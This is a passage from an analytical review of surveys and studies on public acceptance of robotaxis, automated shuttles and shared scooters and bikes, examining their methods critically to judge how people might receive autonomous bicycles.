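Nordhoff concludes that practical beliefs matter most to acceptance, followed by emotional and social beliefs and then moral ones, and that age, gender and similar characteristics predict little. In one of the surveys behind this conclusion, with some 10,000 respondents in more than 100 countries, these characteristics correlated only weakly with acceptance. Most other research also shows modest differences between groups.

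A process model requires data on the same people over time, which Nordhoff recommends collecting. Nearly all surveys about autonomous bicycles are of people who haven't encountered one, and so haven't reached the model's first stage.

The models also fit bystanders badly, because they explain why someone would use a vehicle, and a pedestrian who meets a riderless bicycle isn't deciding whether to use it. Nordhoff acknowledges that acceptance also depends on people outside the vehicle. In one study, people who had taken a test ride in an automated vehicle, with its safety steward hidden from them, expected to be cautious about crossing the road in front of such a vehicle because they didn't trust its behavior and couldn't make eye contact with a driver.

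### Expected benefit

Perceived benefit was the strongest predictor of acceptability in Magdeburg, but that survey couldn't show that one caused the other.

Many Americans expect driverless cars to do more harm than good, so they have no obvious reason to accept the risk. In one wave of YouGov's US survey, 19 percent expected a positive effect on road safety and 39 percent a negative one. The figures were 13 and 28 percent for the economy, 20 and 31 percent for traffic congestion, and 22 and 20 percent for the environment.

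In October 2025, YouGov asked people in Britain whether they would choose a taxi with a human driver or a driverless one if price and convenience were the same, and 85 percent chose the human driver. Their reasons could include safety, jobs or simply liking to have a driver.

Baidu's driverless taxis in Wuhan charged about a third of ordinary taxi fares, so researchers could study people there who had already been offered a benefit. For *From Trial to Deployment*, Cai and Wang (2025) collected 336 usable questionnaires, some at more than 40 pick-up and drop-off points in October 2024 and the rest online in March 2025. Respondents rated 25 statements and, for each of ten real trips, ranked a robotaxi, a taxi or ride-hailing car, public transport and a private car. About half ranked the robotaxi first on at least five trips.

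In the model, what Cai and Wang call "cost sensitivity" had by far the strongest link with choosing the robotaxi (0.79), ahead of stated intention (0.29), and they conclude that economic benefits drive adoption. But the factor's main item is a statement that the respondent would keep using robotaxis frequently even if fares matched or slightly exceeded those of ordinary taxis. A high score therefore means caring less about the discount, so the 0.79 mostly shows that people who like robotaxis even without a discount choose them more often. The paper also lists standard errors of 5.79 and 3.17 with t values of 0.44 and 0.42, which would make both results statistically insignificant. Cai and Wang probably swapped the two columns.

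The survey answers themselves are more informative. Fifty-nine percent of respondents planned to use robotaxis regularly, but 36 percent would keep using them frequently at ordinary taxi prices. The drop suggests that low fares matter to roughly a quarter of respondents, although the two statements differ in more than price. The abstract describes all respondents as actual users, but only 60 percent had ridden in a robotaxi. More than 80 percent were in their twenties or thirties.

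### Trust

Trust here means expecting the vehicle to do what it should. In Wuhan, about two-thirds of respondents agreed that the technology was reliable and stable, yet a factor combining trust with support for pro-robotaxi policies had a negative link with choosing a robotaxi. Trust, intention and willingness to pay tend to go together, so once the model accounts for the other two, the small part of trust that remains can have a positive or negative link with choice. The result therefore doesn't mean that trust puts people off.

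Interviews give a better idea of how trust develops. Users in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) felt more at ease after repeated rides without the problems they had feared. They also trusted the service more because the government supervised it and tests had begun in limited areas with safety operators on board. But it bothered them that the cars lacked human social habits. A robotaxi would wait until the car ahead was fully moving before it reassessed the situation, and might then hesitate so long that it couldn't move at all.

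These interviews were with people who kept riding. People who lost trust after a bad first trip are less likely to be among them, so the interviews probably overstate how reliably experience builds trust.

People also judge the institutions behind the vehicles. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reports that operators make bold safety claims based on studies in US cities. The committee was not convinced that these claims would hold on London's complex streets, and it also heard of vehicles hesitating and making unexpected maneuvers. An operator of autonomous bicycles would face similar questions if its test results came from a closed campus.

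### Perceived safety

When people can choose their reasons from a list, they choose safety most often. In the GLA poll of Londoners in June 2026, respondents could choose up to three concerns about driverless taxis.

| Concern | Chosen by (%) |
|---|---|
| Response to unexpected situations | 48 |
| Road danger or collisions | 41 |
| System failure or technical problems | 39 |
| No human driver | 28 |
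| New and not yet fully tested | 28 |
| Job losses | 25 |
| Hacking | 13 |
| Cost | 12 |
| Privacy and personal data | 7 |
| More congestion | 6 |

Only 4 percent had no concerns. The list of possible concerns is weighted somewhat toward safety, because about half of its options are about whether the vehicle will work properly. Stated reasons also aren't necessarily causes, since someone who simply dislikes the idea may pick the most respectable objection.

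A correlation between safety concern and refusal has the same weakness, since a generally wary person may both worry more and refuse more. In an invented example, each point of safety concern lowers acceptance by 0.2, and each point of general wariness lowers it by a further 0.6. Each point of wariness also raises concern by one point, and wariness accounts for half of the variation in concern. A researcher who measured only concern and acceptance would find that acceptance fell by 0.5 for each point of concern (0.2 + 0.6 × ½). A campaign that reduced concern without changing wariness would raise acceptance by only 0.2 for each point, less than half of the survey estimate.

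Nazari and colleagues tried to separate the two with survey data from California. They jointly estimated three equations, for acceptance of self-driving cars, concern about their safety, and annual miles driven. They let the unexplained parts of the three outcomes correlate, which allowed them to attribute part of the link between concern and refusal to shared causes they hadn't measured. They still name people concerned about safety, people who drive little, and people who watch the cost of a car as groups that policy should address. This is stronger evidence than a simple correlation, but it relies on statistical assumptions that researchers can't fully check with the survey data.

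One concern on Londoners' list, the fear of unexpected situations, applies to an autonomous bicycle at least as much as to a taxi, because cycle paths have dogs, children and people who step sideways without looking. A bicycle would probably do less harm in a collision, but the poll didn't ask how serious people expected a collision to be.

### Loss of control

Bellone and colleagues describe an online survey of 470 people in Germany, none of whom had used an automated vehicle. Belief in the vehicles' safety was most strongly associated with higher intention to use them, and the desire for control with lower intention. The desire for control should matter less for an autonomous bicycle, because the rider steers and brakes it.

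The absence of anyone in charge does carry over. In a survey of roughly 900 students and staff at a Philadelphia university, which Bellone and colleagues also cite, more than two-thirds were willing to take a driverless bus with an operator on board, but only 13 percent were willing to take one without an operator. The same people answered both questions, so differences between groups can't explain the gap of more than 50 points. However, people may exaggerate the contrast when they see two versions side by side. The respondents were also choosing as passengers, who may want staff to deal with other passengers as well as with the software.

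Passengers on automated shuttles have also said in interviews that an operator made them feel safer, as *A Wizard-of-Oz Shuttle as an Experimental Platform* (Dargahi Nobari, Motal and colleagues, 2026) points out. A riderless bicycle has no second seat for an operator, and an operator walking beside it would defeat its purpose. Bystanders might still want a way to stop it or a number to call, but this is a guess based on research with shuttle passengers.

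### Privacy

Privacy was near the bottom of Londoners' concerns, at 7 percent, yet only 17 percent of the same respondents trusted the companies a great deal or a fair amount to collect and analyze their personal data. These answers are compatible because respondents could name only three concerns, and being hit mattered more to them than privacy.

The poll gives no evidence that privacy worries reduce use, and many people use services they don't trust with their data. Passengers agree to an operator's terms, but bystanders have less choice because the vehicle can film them without their agreement.

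### Job losses

In November 2026, Jervis reported that job losses were what Britons feared most about driverless cars. In the June poll of Londoners, job losses ranked sixth. The surveys covered different populations five months apart, and Londoners could choose only three concerns, so those worried about safety could easily have used up their choices before reaching jobs. A question about effects on society would also lead more people to mention jobs than a question about the vehicles. Without the same question in both months, the surveys cannot show whether the fear grew.

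The concern is strong among those who would lose work. Private hire drivers told the London Assembly Transport Committee that they were "desperately worried for their livelihoods". In Wuhan, about 20 percent of the ride-hailing drivers Cai and Wang approached agreed to answer their survey, compared with about half of other people. A survey that misses the most motivated opponents of self-driving vehicles in this way will make the public seem more accepting than it is. In Trikala, some residents opposed the automated bus for political or ideological reasons, which researchers linked to fear of job losses.

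None of these sources measures how much the fear of job losses lowers willingness to ride. An autonomous bicycle would mostly replace the crews who move shared bikes by van, whereas a delivery vehicle travelling alone would replace a courier whom customers meet at the door. People may therefore object more to the delivery vehicle, though apparently nobody has compared the two.

### Riders and non-riders

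In Batur and Pendyala's US survey, people who had ridden in self-driving cars were far more comfortable with them than people who had not, but the ride itself may not be the reason.

Self-selection could produce the whole gap. Suppose that 247 of 1,000 people are comfortable with the cars before anyone rides, the same share as in the survey. If 50 of them take a ride and only 20 of the other 753 do, then 71 percent of riders are comfortable (50 of 70), compared with 21 percent of non-riders (197 of 930). That is almost the same gap as in the survey, even though no ride has changed anyone's mind. It requires only that about 20 percent of comfortable people and 3 percent of the rest try the service, which is quite believable. Rides probably do change some minds, but the comparison can't show how many.

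Comparing riders with similar non-riders is even harder when few respondents have ridden. The Los Angeles County sample in *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* included only about 64 recent users of a driverless ride service, too few for a detailed comparison.

Passengers can select themselves into a survey twice, by choosing to ride and then choosing to answer. Bellone and colleagues studied free automated shuttles in Kongsberg, Helsinki, Tallinn and Gdansk between late 2017 and late 2019. More than 15,000 people rode, and just over 800 answered the questionnaire. Those who answered rated their safety and security very positively. Safety operators collected the answers as a secondary task, and in Kongsberg respondents could enter a lottery for a smartwatch. Bellone and colleagues say the results don't extend to the general public.

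### Before and after a ride

Asking the same people before and after a ride avoids part of this problem, because each person's answers can be compared with their own earlier ones. Long, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Impacts of Riding Comfort on the Attitudes of Riders, Drivers, and Pedestrians*, did this with 161 people on an automated shuttle in Dunedin, Florida, between May and July 2022. The shuttle ran at up to 20 km/h on a 1.6-kilometer loop of open road, with a safety attendant aboard. Before riding, participants rated their comfort on a five-point scale as a passenger, as a pedestrian near the shuttle and as a driver sharing the road with it. They rated it again after at least ten minutes on board, during which a research assistant counted the abrupt stops.

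Rough rides worsened people's attitudes. Abrupt braking concerned participants more when they imagined themselves as drivers near the bus than as passengers or pedestrians. Their attitudes towards sharing the street with the bus, as pedestrians or drivers, also worsened more than their attitudes towards riding it.

The link with braking is fairly good evidence that braking caused unease. Passengers didn't choose how often the bus would brake during their ride, so those on rough and smooth rides should have been similar beforehand. But heavy traffic could have both made the bus brake more and made passengers nervous.

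The downward changes are harder to interpret. Hardly anyone began with a strongly negative view, and only one participant chose "very uncomfortable". Someone who starts at the top of a scale can only stay there or fall, so some decline would appear even if the ride had only random effects. The researchers also describe the first set of questions as about safety and the second as about comfort, a difference that could have shifted some answers.

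Other ride studies had similar results. Long and colleagues note that several found a sizeable minority whose attitudes became more negative, although demonstrations are meant to improve them. Bellone and colleagues mention a Swiss survey of 957 shuttle passengers who felt comfortable and safe overall but complained of sudden braking. Contact from outside the vehicle has also had mixed results. Teams that reanalyzed the Pittsburgh surveys disagree on whether meeting the test cars improved people's opinions by much.

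The Florida participants had experienced the bus from inside before they judged what it would be like to meet it. Nobody can sit on an autonomous bicycle while it drives itself, so even its customers would have to learn how it drives by watching it. If it stopped abruptly whenever someone came near, a passer-by might see this as caution or confusion. The bus study is only weak evidence that people would react badly.

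Researchers could assign rides at random to separate the effect of riding from the effect of who chooses to ride. Dargahi Nobari and colleagues have built a shuttle that makes this easier. A hidden human drives it from behind a wall while up to nine passengers watch the road ahead on three monitors. The human can drive in styles from comfortable to risky, so researchers don't have to wait for software to make a mistake. For ethical reasons, they tell passengers beforehand that there is a driver, so the illusion is partial. A person also brakes and hesitates differently from software. The 2026 paper describes the shuttle but doesn't report whether riding in it changes attitudes.

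### Publicized crashes

Many people never encounter a self-driving vehicle but hear about it when one crashes. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The share of American drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle rose by ten percentage points between the AAA surveys before and after her death.

The timing fits, and the crash probably contributed to the 2018 rise in fear. But the series is not enough to determine how much it contributed or for how long. There was no group of drivers who hadn't heard the news to compare with, and fear rose by even more between 2022 and 2023, when no single death dominated coverage in the same way. By 2022, fear was below its level before the crash, so any effect may well have faded.

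On June 27, 2026, a Waymo car collided with a motorbike on the Old Kent Road in London while turning right out of a queue of traffic. O'Malley (2026) writes in a blog post that a photograph of the scene spread online and that many people took it as conclusive proof that the cars were dangerous. People who comment on a crash photograph are not a representative sample of Londoners, and the June poll closed eight days before the crash, so it can't show whether opinion in the city changed after it.

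An autonomous bicycle would cause less harm in a typical collision and might attract less coverage. But its novelty could make even a minor accident newsworthy, as happened with scooters in Sweden.

### The reputation of shared scooters and bikes

Tennant and colleagues argue that people understand a new technology by anchoring it in something they already know. People anchor self-driving cars mostly in driving, and could well anchor autonomous bicycles in the shared scooters and bikes already on the street. This is an inference, because researchers have studied the reputation of ordinary shared vehicles but not whether people would transfer it to self-driving ones.

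That reputation is often poor in the press. Wallgren, Rexfelt and Nikitas (2023), in *Comparing the bad media-fuelled reputation of e-scooters*, analyzed Swedish news items and counted about five negative comments on e-scooters for every positive one. The items covered how the scooters fit into the city, irresponsible riding, rules, business, sustainability and convenience. At least three news outlets used the headline "The killer fled on an e-scooter" for three different shootings. The researchers doubt that the headline would have mentioned a getaway car.

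Some of the complaints have a basis. Riders have injured pedestrians, taken up their space on the pavement, and left scooters where they block the way. Stockholm had 23,000 scooters in summer 2021, before the city limited each company to 1,500, and since September 2022 Swedish law has banned riding on pavements and parking there outside marked spaces. Yet several studies that Wallgren and colleagues cite found that parked scooters and bikes obstruct pavements less often than motor vehicles do. People may notice scooters more because scooters are new, or because they are used to badly parked cars.

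The researchers also surveyed people in Stockholm and Gothenburg, with nearly equal numbers of scooter users and non-users. Users rated scooters higher on all seven qualities in the survey: safety, speed, eco-friendliness, cost, convenience, fun, and health. They were also more positive about the clarity of the rules and the parking provided. But both groups saw safety, eco-friendliness, cost, and health as weak points, and non-users agreed to some degree that scooters were fast, convenient, and pleasant. As with robotaxis, people who already liked scooters were more likely to become users, so the gap doesn't show that riding scooters improves people's opinions of them.

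### Stereotypes of riders

People judge the riders as well as the machines. The University of Leeds' *The influence of public opinion on shared micromobility schemes* describes a survey by An, Mullen, Zhao and Heinen in Greater Manchester, Utrecht and Malmö, which have different rules and very different levels of shared micromobility. The researchers used the stereotype content model from social psychology, which describes how people see a group mainly in terms of warmth (whether its members seem well-meaning) and competence (whether they seem capable).

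People had a negative view of how users of bikes, e-bikes and e-scooters treat others on the street, but a highly positive view of what the shared schemes could do for transport. The researchers concluded that these stereotypes were important in shaping whether people found the schemes acceptable. The summary gives no effect size, and a survey of this kind can't rule out that opposing a scheme makes people think worse of its riders.

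Automation would change only some of these sources of concern. An autonomous bicycle could move itself off the pavement after a ride, which would resolve complaints about clutter if the software parked it well. But its rider would be as careless or considerate as any other cyclist. When the bicycle travels without a rider, people might blame the operator instead, or might even prefer a machine that always obeys the rules.

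### Six Dutch groups

A poor image doesn't necessarily stop people from wanting to use shared vehicles. *Drivers and barriers to integrating shared micromobility with public transport* used answers that 1,891 people in the Netherlands gave to two survey panels in the summer of 2024. The researchers sorted them into six groups by attitude, using the same kind of latent class method as the European survey of 2019. In the table, zero is the population average, and a positive score means stronger agreement.

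| Group | Share of population (%) | Intends to use | Easy to use | Good public image | Mopeds fun and safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mobility positives | 22 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 1.24 | −0.50 |
| Car-oriented sharing neutrals | 35 | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.34 | 0.02 |
| Older apprehensive sharers | 8 | 0.16 | −0.45 | 0.20 | −0.96 |
| Young eager adopters | 14 | 1.14 | 0.68 | −0.20 | 0.55 |
| (Shared) Mobility avoiders | 12 | −1.42 | −0.88 | 0.32 | −1.40 |
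| Skilled sharing sceptics | 9 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

The researchers list public image among the strongest predictors of adoption, along with ease of use, physical safety and confidence with technology. The table gives better evidence for ease of use than for image. Young eager adopters want to use shared vehicles the most, although they think doing so makes them look slightly bad. Mobility avoiders want to use them the least, yet rate their image above average.

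Image may matter more to people who share the street with the vehicles than to those who ride them, but the survey's questions were about respondents' own travel. The older apprehensive sharers, perhaps the most interesting group for an autonomous fleet, are fairly open to using shared vehicles but find them difficult and unsafe. A bicycle that came to their door would save them looking for one, but they would still have to unlock it with an app and ride it in traffic.

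Attitudes also matched choices only loosely. The same respondents had completed a choice experiment about getting from the train station to their destination, and the researchers had sorted them into three further classes by their choices. The class most open to sharing included 49 percent of the young eager adopters and 38 percent of the mobility avoiders, who said they had the least intention of using shared vehicles. It included 42 percent of the shared mobility positives, about the same as the 43 percent of all respondents.

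Both exercises were hypothetical, and the choice experiment measured trade-offs, such as time and cost, that the attitude statements did not cover. Even so, an 11-point difference between the keenest and the most reluctant group is small. If attitudes to ordinary shared vehicles predict choices among those vehicles this weakly, they are unlikely to predict well who would order a self-driving one.
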